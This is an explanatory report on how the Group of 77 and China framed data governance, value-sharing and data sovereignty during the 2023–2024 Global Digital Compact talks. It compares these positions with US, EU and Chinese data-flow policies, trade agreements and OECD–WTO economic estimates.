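# The Group of 77 and China on data governance and data sovereignty in UN negotiations

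## The Group of 77 and China and its demands on data

The Group of 77 and China (the Group) is the bloc through which developing countries negotiate economic and development questions at the United Nations. In 2023, the Group put forward a common position on data while UN members were preparing the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024. The Group demands that data cross borders in ways that respect national authority and serve development, that developing countries receive a fairer share of the value made from data, and that governments write the rules in a body open to all states.

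### Membership and working method

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group on 15 June 1964 in Geneva, at the end of the first United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). A United Nations (2014) history traces the Group to a joint declaration presented to the General Assembly in 1963 on behalf of 75 developing countries. *60 years of Contribution of the Group of 77 and China* (Li and Danish, 2024) describes the grievance behind its founding, which was that newly independent states sold raw materials cheaply, on terms that none of them could change alone. The Group's position today applies the same grievance to data.

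The Group of 77 now has 134 members but has kept its original name. Li and Danish, writing for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, say the developing world has 86.4 per cent of the world's population and produces 58 per cent of its output.

China's status in the Group of 77 is unusual. The Group gives its size on one of its pages as "133 countries Member States plus China" and adds that it has only one type of membership. China does not regard itself as a member. A foreign ministry spokesman called China the Group's "closest cooperation partner" in Xinhua's *China firmly stands with G77 in safeguarding int'l fairness, justice* (2024). According to *The Group of 77 and Global Dialogue* (Baumann, Novoselova and colleagues, 2024), this arrangement lets China influence common positions without formally binding itself to them. China also pursues its own data initiatives outside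 the Group.

The Group's chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. In New York, Cuba held it in 2023, Uganda in 2024 and Iraq in 2025, and Iraq handed it to Uruguay on 14 January 2026 (Group of 77, 2026). Geneva has a separate chapter with its own chair, which Kenya took over for 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Attends the Chairmanship handover ceremony of G77 and China*, 2026). UN talks on data take place in both cities, so the country that speaks for the Group depends on the city as well as the year.

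Every common position rests on consensus, which in UN practice means that nobody objects. Outsiders know little about how the Group reaches consensus, and Baumann and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from confidential interviews with delegates, UN staff and independent experts. Delegates meet in person, almost daily. They have no system for submitting written comments, and nobody circulates minutes. The chair steers the discussion but cannot decide for the Group. For each text under negotiation, a delegate with an interest in the subject usually volunteers to represent everyone. This negotiator has no authorised fallback position, so if the other side offers a compromise, he or she has to go back to the Group and reopen its internal discussions. In formal meetings the chair's delegation reads out the agreed statement. Members may then speak in their own names to endorse it and add national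 points.

Interviewees estimated that between 10 and 30 countries do most of the group's work. Many missions have only five to ten staff, and a delegate from a small state estimated that the regular coordination meetings alone would take up half her working week. Another delegate reportedly complained that he could not argue with his colleagues about artificial intelligence, a subject as technical as data governance, because he had neither instructions from his capital nor a sound analysis to draw on.

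A text that 134 governments can accept tends to be general, because each specific clause, such as a duty to store data at home or a tax on platforms, gives some member a reason to object. The absence of an issue from a Group statement is therefore weak evidence of what members want. The Group can be inflexible even when its wording is vague, because delegates defend sentences that were hard to agree on. Some of the harsher judgements in Baumann and colleagues come from northern diplomats, who negotiate against the Group in these talks. Li and Danish see the members' diversity as a strength and point to gains the Group has made through unity, including a fund for climate losses in 2022.

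### The terms of the dispute

Data governance means the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, hold, use, share and move data, and on what conditions. It includes privacy law and rules on government access and competition between platforms.

Cross-border data flows are transfers of data from one country to another for storage, processing or use, as when a clinic in Accra keeps its records on a server in Ireland. Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside the country. Ghana would be imposing it if its parliament required such records to stay on servers in Ghana. Data sovereignty is a looser idea. It means a claim to authority over data, here usually a state's claim over data produced in its territory or by its people. A state can assert it without requiring localisation, for instance by insisting that its privacy law still applies to the clinic's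 records in Ireland.

The remaining distinction is between an intergovernmental process, in which states alone decide the rules, even if they listen to others first, and a multistakeholder process, in which companies, civil society, academics and engineers also take part. The preparations for the Compact had elements of both, since non-state groups could address the consultations, but states then negotiated the text. In its *Oral Statement UN Global Digital Compact Thematic Deep Dives* (2023), for example, the digital-rights organisation Access Now warned delegates about the exploitation of data on journalists and activists.

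### How a country comes to buy back its own data

The economic case behind the Group's position comes from UNCTAD's *Digital Economy Report 2021* (2021). UNCTAD began as the 1964 conference and is now the UN's permanent body for trade and development.

Suppose a foreign company runs a ride-hailing app in Lagos. The app records where and when each passenger travels and at what price. The company sends millions of these records to data centres abroad, combines them with records from other cities and processes them into what UNCTAD calls digital intelligence, such as demand forecasts, traffic models and training material for AI systems. The data gain commercial value only once they are combined and processed, and that value goes to the company that controls them. The skilled jobs and profits arise largely where the processing happens. The company can then sell the traffic model to Lagos's own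 planners, so that, in UNCTAD's terms, the country supplies the raw data and pays for the intelligence made from them.

UNCTAD uses the term "data value chain" for the process of collecting, analysing and using data. Countries develop by adding value along this chain, as a cocoa exporter might by making chocolate.

UNCTAD points out that the comparison with commodities is limited because data are non-rival, meaning that many people can use the same data at once without using them up. Nigeria does not run out of traffic records when a copy leaves the country, but it lacks access to the combined dataset, which the platform can close to everyone else, and the means to process it. Since creating value requires both raw data and the capacity to work on them, a law that only keeps data on local servers would add little in a country without the engineers, computing power and firms to exploit them.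 UNCTAD's reasoning supports investment, training and access to data at least as well as it supports localisation, and it recommended that data should flow "as freely as necessary and possible", with the benefits distributed equitably.

In 2021 UNCTAD found that this capacity was overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States and China. Together they had half of the world's hyperscale (very largest) data centres, 94 per cent of the funding for AI start-ups over the previous five years and almost 90 per cent of the market value of the largest digital platforms. China speaks alongside countries that fear becoming suppliers of raw data, but its own companies are among the few that process such data on a global scale.

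More recent figures show little sign that data infrastructure is spreading to more countries. Andaman Partners' *Global Data Centre Infrastructure Is Highly Concentrated* (2026) gives the United States over 4,200 data centres, far more than any other country, and describes Africa as largely absent. The consultancy's figure counts sites regardless of their size. Financial Nigeria's *Digital services boom widens global trade gap, UNCTAD says* reports UNCTAD's warning that computing power, data, finance and expertise remain concentrated in a small number of countries and firms.

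Trade statistics point the same way. UNCTAD's *Digital economy and technology*, updated in September 2026, covers services that can be delivered over a network. In 2025, developed economies exported almost $4.2 trillion of these services, three quarters of the world total, while developing economies exported an estimated $1.3 trillion. Developing economies' exports grew slightly faster, by 10 per cent compared with 9 per cent, but the gap still widened by roughly $200 billion because they started from a much lower base. The category includes banking and consultancy, so it measures the data economy only indirectly.

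Digital investment is also uneven within the developing world. UNCTAD (2025) found that about 80 per cent of greenfield projects (investments built from scratch) in the Global South's digital sectors went to ten countries, most of them Asian. A poor country in the Group may be as far behind the Group's richer members as it is behind Europe.

### The statement of 24 April 2023

The Group brought this argument into the Compact negotiations at a New York consultation on data protection, chaired by the ambassadors of Sweden and Rwanda. According to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and tech ministers discuss AI, data flows, digital infrastructure*, the organisers' guiding questions began with the individual's right to privacy. But Cuba, speaking for the Group of 77 (2023), argued that data protection is "only one aspect of data governance" and that the larger problem is a lack of governance.

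The statement begins with the digital divide. The Group describes a new gap along the data value chain, in addition to the old one in internet access, and warns that developing countries are at grave risk of becoming mere providers of raw data to global platforms. It cites UNCTAD's report for this and repeats several sentences nearly word for word, including one from the Secretary-General's preface. It omits UNCTAD's point that these countries would also have to pay for the intelligence obtained from their data.

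The Group says developing countries need infrastructure, skills, legal frameworks, technology transfer and help in building capacity to use data themselves. It also calls for competition and tax policies that address the concentration of gains and market power. Its stated aim is "equal participation in the data value chain".

The Group also argues that anyone can use ungoverned data to track, target or injure people, and that without governance the divides between countries will keep growing. It says that everyone should get a fair share of the benefits of data, that the rules "cannot be unilaterally defined", and that the UN has to play a key role so that all developing countries have a voice. Its reasons for common rules include the dominance of some platforms, the fragmentation of the internet and the effect that some countries' regulations have on others. It ends by asking that global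 governance make data-sharing possible while supporting national priorities, and that the Compact contain concrete actions.

All three of the Group's demands appear here, but some are much clearer than others. The claim to a fairer share of value is the clearest, though the Group proposes no fund, levy or formula for payment, and speaks of benefits for people rather than for states. The demand for national authority over data flows is much less clear, and rests on the reference to national priorities and the complaint that other countries' rules spill over. The Group also endorses global data-sharing, and does not ask for data localisation or a right to stop transfers.

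The demand on rule-making falls in between. The Group wants the UN at the centre and rejects rules that a few powers set for everyone, but it does not ask that states alone decide. Its statement does not use the word "intergovernmental" or take up UNCTAD's suggestion that the world may need a new international body for data. The Group recommends "broad consultation" and "joint contribution and shared benefits", wording very close to a formula that Chinese diplomats use for global governance generally. Baumann and colleagues document Chinese phrases in other texts that the Group's members support, but the similarity here does not prove that China drafted the passage.

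The speech was mild for Cuba, which interviewees in the same study placed among the members most set on confronting the global North. The restraint on data is consistent with a consensus text on a subject where many members had not yet formed a view.

### Havana, Kampala and the word "sovereignty"

At a summit in Havana on 15–16 September 2023, the Group's heads of state and government adopted a declaration on the role of science, technology and innovation in development. The Third South Summit, a meeting of the Group's highest decision-making body, adopted its outcome document in Kampala on 21–22 January 2024. The Kampala document remains the Group's reference point. In the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), of 25 September, foreign ministers reaffirmed their commitment to implement it in full.

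The Kampala document's passage on tax bears on the question of who makes rules. In late 2023 African states had led a resolution through the General Assembly, by 125 votes to 48, to begin work on a UN framework for tax cooperation. The Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024) explains that northern governments had long wanted to leave tax to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. At Kampala the Group adopted the African initiative as its own and called on all countries to negotiate in good faith. Developing countries were moving rule-making on tax into a body where they hold the majority, and the demand for a central UN role on data follows the same logic.

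In April 2023 the Group did not use the term "data sovereignty" or even the word "sovereignty". Its ministers invoke national sovereignty in the 2026 declaration as a principle of the UN Charter that applies to relations between states generally, and they insist on the "intergovernmental nature" of the UN when they discuss its internal reform. Others were already using the term "data sovereignty", sometimes critically. Tech Monitor reported in 2021 that the American cloud company Salesforce saw growing "data sovereignty" policies as a danger to the recovery from the pandemic. The term only loosely fits the Group's founding statement on data. It covers the statement's concern for national priorities but not most of the rest, which is about money, capacity and participation in decisions.

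## The positions of the United States, the European Union and China, and divisions within the Group

Diplomats usually contrast data sovereignty with the free flow of data, the principle that data should cross borders without restriction, with limited exceptions. Some American trade agreements and the European Union's internal market follow this principle, but neither power applies it across all its policies. China restricts data exports while offering to cooperate with other countries.

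### The United States

The American version of free data flow rests on two treaty clauses. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, bars governments from prohibiting or restricting transfers of information, including personal information, that a company needs for its business. It also bars them from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of operating in the country. A government may still restrict transfers for a legitimate public purpose if it does not discriminate arbitrarily and goes no further than necessary, and the other parties can challenge the restriction before a trade panel. The United States had secured similar terms from Japan, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, and it sought them at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where some members began talks on electronic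 commerce in 2019.

On 25 October 2023 American negotiators gave up that attempt and withdrew their support for proposals on data flows, the location of servers and the disclosure of source code. The US Trade Representative said many countries were reviewing their approach to data and needed "enough policy space for those debates to unfold", in a statement reprinted by NCCU (2023), a university in Taiwan. Developing countries had been asking for years for policy space, which is a government's freedom to choose its own laws without breaching international commitments. China asked why the Americans had changed their minds and got no answer, according to Kanth (2023) in *WTO*, a report for the Third World Network. The South Centre, a think tank, said in *SC Statement on USTR JSI E-Commerce Decision, 15 November 2023* (2023) that the reversal validated what governments in the Global South had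 argued for seven years, but warned that other clauses still in the draft would harm their digital industries. The agreements with Mexico, Canada and Japan stayed in force.

Four months later the United States began to restrict some data flows itself. President Biden ordered limits on bulk data transfers to named countries, and the Justice Department's rule took effect in April 2025. The rule bars or limits deals that would give China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans. For precise location data, the threshold is data from more than 1,000 devices. Four of the six countries belong to the Group. The restrictions depend on who might obtain the data, and the rule does not generally require data to be stored in the United States.

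The second Trump administration has gone back to opposing other countries' data restrictions. On 18 February 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent a cable instructing American diplomats to lobby against data localisation and similar laws, according to Reuters' *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026). Rubio argued that such laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, limit AI and cloud services, and make censorship easier. He called the EU's privacy law unnecessarily burdensome and accused China of bundling infrastructure projects with restrictive data policies to gain access to data for surveillance. He also told the diplomats to promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which the United States, Japan, Mexico and others set up in 2022.

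New trade deals increase the pressure on countries to accept this position. By August 2026 the United States had concluded ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, according to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), an explainer by CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies. Nine of the partners belong to the Group: Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan and Malaysia. The tenth is Taiwan. CCIA treats the commitments as binding, but each agreement takes effect only once both sides have completed their domestic procedures. All ten forbid the partner to discriminate against American digital services. If Bangladesh breaks its commitments and consultations fail, its agreement lets the United States reimpose the tariffs it announced in April 2025.

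The promises on data differ by partner. Malaysia committed to ensure the transfer of data "across trusted borders", according to USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. Indonesia agreed in July 2025 to recognise the United States as a jurisdiction with adequate data protection under Indonesian law, according to a White House statement quoted by the news agency ANTARA. Indonesia signed the full agreement on 19 February 2026, a day after Rubio's cable. Indonesian associations and experts warned that the pact significantly narrows the country's room to regulate data, The Jakarta Post reported in *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026).

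### The European Union

The EU comes closest to allowing free flow of data within its borders. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law since 2018, stops member states from blocking the movement of personal data within the Union on privacy grounds, and a companion regulation bans most national localisation requirements for other data.

Personal data can leave the EU only if they remain protected. The easiest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data to an essentially equivalent standard. Companies can then send data there without further authorisation. Argentina and Uruguay, both members of the Group, have such decisions. For most other destinations, a company signs standard contract clauses approved by the Commission and checks that local law does not make them ineffective. In 2023 the Group complained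 about the effect of some countries' regulations on others. That complaint applies readily to this system, since the Commission alone decides which countries' laws are adequate.

Even the United States has an insecure arrangement with the EU for transferring personal data. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020. The current one relies partly on the independence of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the US Supreme Court has since given the president more power to remove FTC commissioners. European data protection authorities asked the European Commission to assess whether the arrangement still works, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026).

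The EU accepts bans on data localisation in its trade agreements, such as the one it signed with Singapore in 2025, but reserves the right to protect personal data. It supports the free flow of data provided that privacy is protected, a condition that non-European companies may experience as a restriction.

Europeans now also talk about sovereignty in economic terms. *Digital sovereignty* (Burwell and Propp, 2026) explains that data sovereignty in the EU at first meant mainly the protection of personal data, but now also includes the ability of European businesses and governments to exploit data generated in Europe. It cites a European Parliament estimate that the EU depends on other countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. In 2021 three American companies held 65 per cent of the EU's cloud market. The Group makes similar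 complaints, but the EU is much richer and has far more power to set rules.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published a technology sovereignty package. Its proposed cloud law has four assurance levels, from keeping data in the EU to full European ownership and control of the provider. At a workshop DFRLab describes, supporters of strict ownership rules argued that American courts and agencies can compel an American provider wherever it stores the data. Opponents replied that such rules would be expensive and that European alternatives of comparable size did not yet exist.

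The European Commission opened a consultation on data sovereignty on 8 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on international data sovereignty challenges*. It asked companies about localisation rules in other countries, forced access to sensitive data and discrimination against European operators. MLex's *Evidence of foreign barriers to data sovereignty sought by EU* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the deadline from 8 to 15 September. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sees the consultation as widening the debate on data transfers from personal to non-personal data. About a month before the consultation opened, the Commission had proposed a cloud law whose lowest level is itself a form of localisation.

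### China

China's transfer rules resemble the EU's in form but leave more to the discretion of officials. Under laws that took effect between 2017 and 2021, operators of critical infrastructure must store personal data and "important data" in China. Important data are those whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public. Any company exporting important data needs a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since March 2024, companies have also needed an assessment to export personal data on more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal data on more than 10,000. Smaller exports require a standard contract or a certificate, or are exempt.

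Internationally, China has put forward two non-binding sets of principles. The Global Data Security Initiative of 2020 calls on states to respect one another's authority over data. It says they should not make their companies bring home data collected overseas, or use companies to take data from another country without that country's permission. The Global Cross-border Data Flow Cooperation Initiative of November 2024 endorses transfers for ordinary business and accepts that states may regulate them, but opposes discriminatory restrictions on particular countries. American limits on data going to China, announced nine months earlier, are an example.

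The World Internet Conference's *Chair's Statement of Global Development Initiative Digital Cooperation Forum 2024* (2024) called on all parties to support both initiatives and listed obstacles to cross-border data flow among the problems of the digital economy. The Cyberspace Administration, one of the forum's hosts, decides what data may leave China. The Chinese approach appeals to developing countries because it recognises every government's authority over data, but it provides little guidance on how to earn anything from data.

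The World Data Organization held its first general meeting in Beijing on 30 March 2026. *China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing* (Cheng, 2026) describes it as a non-governmental, non-profit platform, rather than an intergovernmental body like the WTO. It cannot make rules that bind states. It has over 200 members from more than 40 countries, including companies, universities, think tanks, financial institutions and international organisations, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). It told Cheng that it aims to become an influential hub for data governance by around 2030. Muhammadou Kah, who chairs the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development and is a vice chair of the UN working group on data governance, appeared at the inaugural assembly, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Ambassador Kah Featured at the World Data Organization*. The organisation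 gives China its own forum on data, but its members include companies and it is outside the UN, where the Group wants the rules made.

### A hypothetical case: Kenyan trip data on a foreign server

Under Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, a ride-hailing company in Nairobi that wanted to move its passengers' names, phone numbers, routes and fares to a server abroad would generally have to show the country's data commissioner that it had suitable safeguards. The government may also require certain kinds of processing to be done on servers in Kenya, on grounds of strategic interest or to protect revenue.

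If Kenya had accepted clauses like those in the North American agreement, the company could move the records. Kenya could keep its privacy law, but an order to process the data locally would breach the treaty's ban on localisation unless an exception applied. The American bulk-data rule would not help Kenyan passengers because it protects only data about Americans.

Under rules like the EU's, the company could send the records freely to any country whose data protection Kenya had found adequate. For other destinations, it would need contract clauses or another safeguard. The rules would not cover traffic counts that no longer identify anyone, so the company could freely export these counts, which might be the part city planners most want to buy.

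Under rules like China's, the routes would count as sensitive personal data, and 200,000 passengers would put the company well over the threshold for a security assessment. The regulator could refuse the transfer. If officials classed some of the records, such as traffic around military bases, as important data, the company would need an assessment regardless of the number of passengers.

None of these transfer rules would require the company to pay Kenya or to give Nairobi's planners the traffic model it builds from the records. To get a fairer share of the value, Kenya would need other tools, such as taxes, competition law or a duty to share data. American trade policy can restrict some of these tools too. In its agreement with the United States, Malaysia also promised not to impose digital services taxes or require American platforms to pay into a domestic fund, according to USTR.

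### Trade rules that divide the Group

Members of the Group were already split over data in June 2019, at the G20 summit in Osaka. Japan, the host, promoted "data free flow with trust" and launched the Osaka Track, a political process meant to support the WTO talks on electronic commerce. India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the declaration. Indian officials argued that developing countries needed room to build their own digital industries and that any discussion should include all WTO members. Argentina, Brazil and Saudi Arabia signed, as did China and several Group members attending as guests, including Senegal, Singapore and Vietnam.

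Some members have gone further and accepted free-flow clauses in treaties. Brunei, Chile, Malaysia, Peru, Singapore and Vietnam belong to the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, which protects business data transfers and restricts localisation on terms close to the American ones. China and Indonesia are among the parties to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian agreement with similar clauses but much wider exceptions. Under it, each government decides for itself whether a restriction is necessary for its public policy, and the others cannot dispute measures that it considers essential to its security. A country can therefore accept these clauses and give up very little. India left the negotiations in 2019.

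The WTO talks produced a text without such a clause. On 28 March 2026, 66 WTO members adopted it on an interim basis. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) lists as participants China, the EU and about 20 members of the Group, including Argentina, Benin, Malaysia, Peru and the Philippines. It does not list Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa or the Group's two current chairs, Uruguay and Kenya.

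Parties to the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce must have a legal framework for personal data and may not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions between them. They may restrict data transfers to protect privacy if their law includes some general way for data to leave. The agreement leaves data flows and localisation for possible later negotiations. Developing countries can take up to five years, extendable by up to two, to apply provisions they find difficult. China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, called for timely implementation in DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint press release by the Australian, Japanese and Singaporean governments. The agreement needs 45 acceptances to take effect, and its sponsors are aiming for mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by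 mid-2027*.

The United States did not join, even though the text no longer contained the clauses it had stopped supporting. Kanth reports that it objected to the exceptions for security and personal data, among other things. India's objection is older and procedural. In 2021, India and South Africa argued that a subset of members could not negotiate new rules inside the WTO without everyone's consent. Their argument matches the Group's demand for a body open to all states, but many of the Group's members have decided not to wait for one.

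Customs duties caused another split in the Group at the same conference in Cameroon. Brazil, a member of the Group, and Turkey, a non-member, blocked an extension of the WTO's 28-year-old moratorium on duties on electronic transmissions, according to Reuters' *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* (2026). Malaysia, by contrast, had promised Washington that it would support a permanent moratorium.

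### The OECD–WTO estimates and the question of who gains

OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) is the fullest attempt to quantify these choices. It uses trade statistics and a survey of businesses in a model of the world economy. In the model, restrictions make exporting more expensive, safeguards make customers more willing to buy, and localisation raises the cost of managing data. The report compares eight hypothetical scenarios with the existing situation.

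| If all countries… | World exports | World GDP |
|---|---|---|
| removed their rules on data flows | −2.12% | −0.91% |
| allowed flows with safeguards | +3.60% | +1.77% |
| restricted flows to rival geopolitical blocs | −1.76% | −0.94% |
| restricted all flows | −8.45% | −4.53% |
| removed localisation rules | +0.26% | +0.18% |
| required local storage but allowed transfers | +0.19% | +0.04% |
| required local storage and banned transfers in finance, telecoms and IT | −0.95% | −0.56% |
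| required local storage and banned transfers in all sectors | −8.49% | −4.63% |

These results give little support to completely unregulated flows, because the losses from reduced trust exceed the savings from cheaper trade. In the same results, most of the harm comes from bans on transfers. A local storage requirement alone produces a tiny gain, because some countries would be relaxing stricter rules to adopt it.

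The OECD and WTO estimate that poorer countries would gain most from allowing data to flow across borders with safeguards. GDP would rise by about 5 per cent in low-income economies and 4.3 per cent in lower-middle-income ones, compared with 0.5 per cent in rich ones. If all flows were restricted, GDP would fall by around 2.5 per cent in low-income economies and about 5.3 per cent in rich ones. The OECD and WTO conclude that poorer countries may be harming themselves by restricting data to build up their own industries.

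The size of the trust effect depends heavily on the survey, which drew 85 full responses from 32 economies in 2022. About a third of the firms said they did not know what the rules cost or gained them. The firms were also judging rules they have to follow, so the figures are more useful for comparing the costs of policies than for forecasting.

A defender of the Group's position can accept the ranking and still object that aggregate gains do not show who benefits. The model shows how gains are split between richer and poorer countries, but not how they are split between a foreign platform and the drivers, local rivals and tax authority of the country where it operates. GDP counts what a country produces, including profits that go to owners abroad. Kenya's GDP could therefore rise while most of the profit from Kenyan trip data went abroad, the outcome UNCTAD warned of.

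The model also leaves out economies of scale and network effects, the advantages a platform gains by being large. OECD/WTO acknowledge that some economists think restrictive industrial policy might work because of these advantages, and that no trade model that included them was available. The omission does not prove that restrictions would help Kenya, which would bear the higher trade costs whether or not a local rival emerged.

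## The data section of the Global Digital Compact, 2023–2024

UN members worked on the Compact from January 2023 to September 2024. Two ambassadors ran the talks as co-facilitators. Sweden's ambassador served throughout, with Rwanda's in 2023 and Zambia's in 2024. The co-facilitators wrote a new draft after each round of comments in 2024. Changes between drafts show what the co-facilitators thought every member could accept, but seldom show who had asked for the changes.

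### Positions before the first draft

On 30 January 2023 Cuba's ambassador presented the Group of 77's first list of priorities, a dozen digital issues that included data protection and "ending technological monopoly" but not data governance. The ambassador also insisted that member states drive the process throughout. The Group set out a fuller position on data that April. According to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, the UN Secretary-General had a more ambitious idea, a separate Global Data Compact in which countries would converge on common principles.

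By 12 February 2024, with drafting about to begin, the Group had added data governance to its demands for the Compact. Uganda's deputy ambassador, speaking for the Group of 77, said the UN needed to "play a key role in advancing a balanced global data governance". He also wanted the Compact to reaffirm each state's sovereign right to set its own rules for internet use and to govern the digital sphere within its jurisdiction, in conformity with international law. This sovereignty language had not appeared in the April 2023 statement. The Group applied it to the internet and the digital sphere generally, and called for a UN role on data in a separate sentence.

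On 29 February the Group of 77 called for "international rules on inclusive data governance and data protection" that reflect the views and interests of all countries. It also wanted to avoid monopolies, and it wanted more cooperation on data for development so that cross-border flows would bring the greatest development gains. The Group did not say whether the rules should be binding or who should draft them.

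Some individual members went further than the Group at the same meeting, according to the machine-generated record in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024). Colombia said developing countries supply vast amounts of data but lack the infrastructure to store them and benefit from them. Bangladesh wanted digital sovereignty to be one of the Compact's principles and wanted mechanisms to pay individuals for their personal data. The co-facilitators included neither idea in the data section. China endorsed the Group's statement and spoke mainly about internet access and AI.

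In its written contribution, the United States asked for legal limits on government access to sensitive data, principles that promote trust in cross-border data flows, and data governance that respects human rights. It argued that expert bodies and multistakeholder forums would handle some digital topics better than the Compact, and proposed nothing on sharing the value of data. The European Union (2023) cited its own privacy law as an example, which it said countries in Africa, Asia and the Americas had echoed. It wanted individuals and companies to control the data they help to produce, whereas the Group was concerned with how countries share in the gains from data.

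Some non-state organisations also wanted a larger UN role. A network of data organisations argued in the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *The Global Digital Compact is an opportunity to set a baseline* (2024) that some existing frameworks put the free flow of data first, while others put sovereignty or privacy first. It thought the UN could set a common baseline because it has the broadest membership of any such body.

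### The zero draft and the first revision

The co-facilitators circulated the first text, called the zero draft, in early April 2024. Its fourth objective, according to the full text in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, was to "advance equitable international data governance". States would have invited two UN commissions to convene an "intergovernmental multistakeholder process" to agree on definitions and standards, a phrase that combined the two models in dispute. On cross-border flows, states would have promised to look for ways to "maximize data flows" and to implement Data Free Flow with Trust by 2030, the concept that had divided the Group's members at Osaka in 2019.

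CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, told a UN session on 24 April that industry supported Data Free Flow with Trust. It also warned against creating a new bureaucracy (CCIA, 2024).

The Group had responded on 5 April, welcoming a separate section on international data governance as a priority. It repeated that data flows should maximise development gains "in mutually beneficial ways" and added that they should be "orderly" and in line with international law. It did not define "orderly", which suggests that flows should be regulated but leaves open whether by each government or under a common set of rules. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also promises "orderly" and free flows, but the shared word is weak evidence of who drafted the Group's sentence. The Group did not mention Data Free Flow with Trust by name.

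In the same statement, the Group asked to postpone the first reading, planned for 12 April, so that delegations could consult their capitals. The co-facilitators held the reading on 2–3 May, according to IISD (2024).

Their first revision, dated 15 May, was the closest of all the drafts to the Group's position on who should make the rules. Its objective, as reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), was "responsible and equitable international data governance". It dropped the commitment to Data Free Flow with Trust, although states would still enable data "to flow with trust". States would recognise that uncoordinated rules had contributed to "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it". They would call for the equal participation of all countries and give the UN "a key role" in harmonising data governance, the same words the Group had used in February.

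The most ambitious addition was a new process in the General Assembly. Two co-facilitators, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, would open talks "towards a framework for international data governance" during the session that began in September 2024. The aim was consensus by 2030 on areas such as principles and common standards for collecting, storing, using and transferring data. Companies and civil society would collaborate, but the talks would take place in the General Assembly, whose members are states.

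The Group of 77 gave a short response on 16 May, a day after the draft appeared, and did not mention data. It praised the co-facilitators for cutting the text from more than 70 pages to 13, acknowledged that they had included several of its key points, and said it would study the draft further. A bloc that works by consensus could hardly have said much so soon, but it did not use this occasion to defend the proposal that would have given it the most.

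### How "international" disappeared

The co-facilitators removed the word from the title in the second revision, published on 26 June 2024, after meetings scheduled for earlier that month. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) states the objective as "equitable and interoperable data governance". Interoperable data systems or legal regimes can work together without being identical, so the new title no longer implied a single international regime.

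The co-facilitators also weakened the proposed talks. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) lists the changes. The "framework" became "arrangements", which "could" rather than would cover a list of subjects. The Assembly could wait until its 81st session, beginning in September 2026, to appoint people to lead the talks. States would first turn to a multistakeholder dialogue in the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), an intergovernmental body that UNCTAD serves in Geneva.

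Five days later, the EU gave the closest thing to a public explanation. In *EU Statement* (2024), its ambassador welcomed the link to the CSTD because the EU "cannot support an intergovernmental framework in that critical space". He also opposed centralised multilateral structures that would marginalise companies, engineers and civil society. The statement is good evidence of the EU's objection, but weaker evidence that the EU alone caused the change, because he was reacting to a draft that had already changed. American officials and business groups had also argued against UN processes that duplicated existing work.

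The Group had itself been wary of new institutions. In its April statement, it said it would consider new mechanisms only if they filled gaps or reinforced existing arrangements, and it pointed to their cost during the UN's cash shortage. It did not apply this condition to data specifically, but a dialogue in an existing commission met it more easily than a new process in the General Assembly.

The co-facilitators circulated a third revision on 12 July under a silence procedure. The draft would count as agreed unless a government objected within 72 hours, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). Many objected, and Surasky (2024), in *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, names the EU, the Group, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among them. The co-facilitators had not published the draft, so companies and civil society organisations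 had to rely on a leaked copy.

That copy, dated 11 July, contains most of the final wording on data. United Nations (2024) replaces the General Assembly talks with a CSTD working group. Sharing the benefits of data appears for the first time as a subject for recommendations, and data are to flow "to mutual benefit", close to the phrase the Group had used in April. But the co-facilitators deleted the sentence on asymmetric concentrations and reduced the UN's key role in harmonisation to "a role" in building capacity. They also added "approaches" to the title. Surasky thought this considerably lowered the ambition, since states would now promote approaches to data governance rather than data governance itself.

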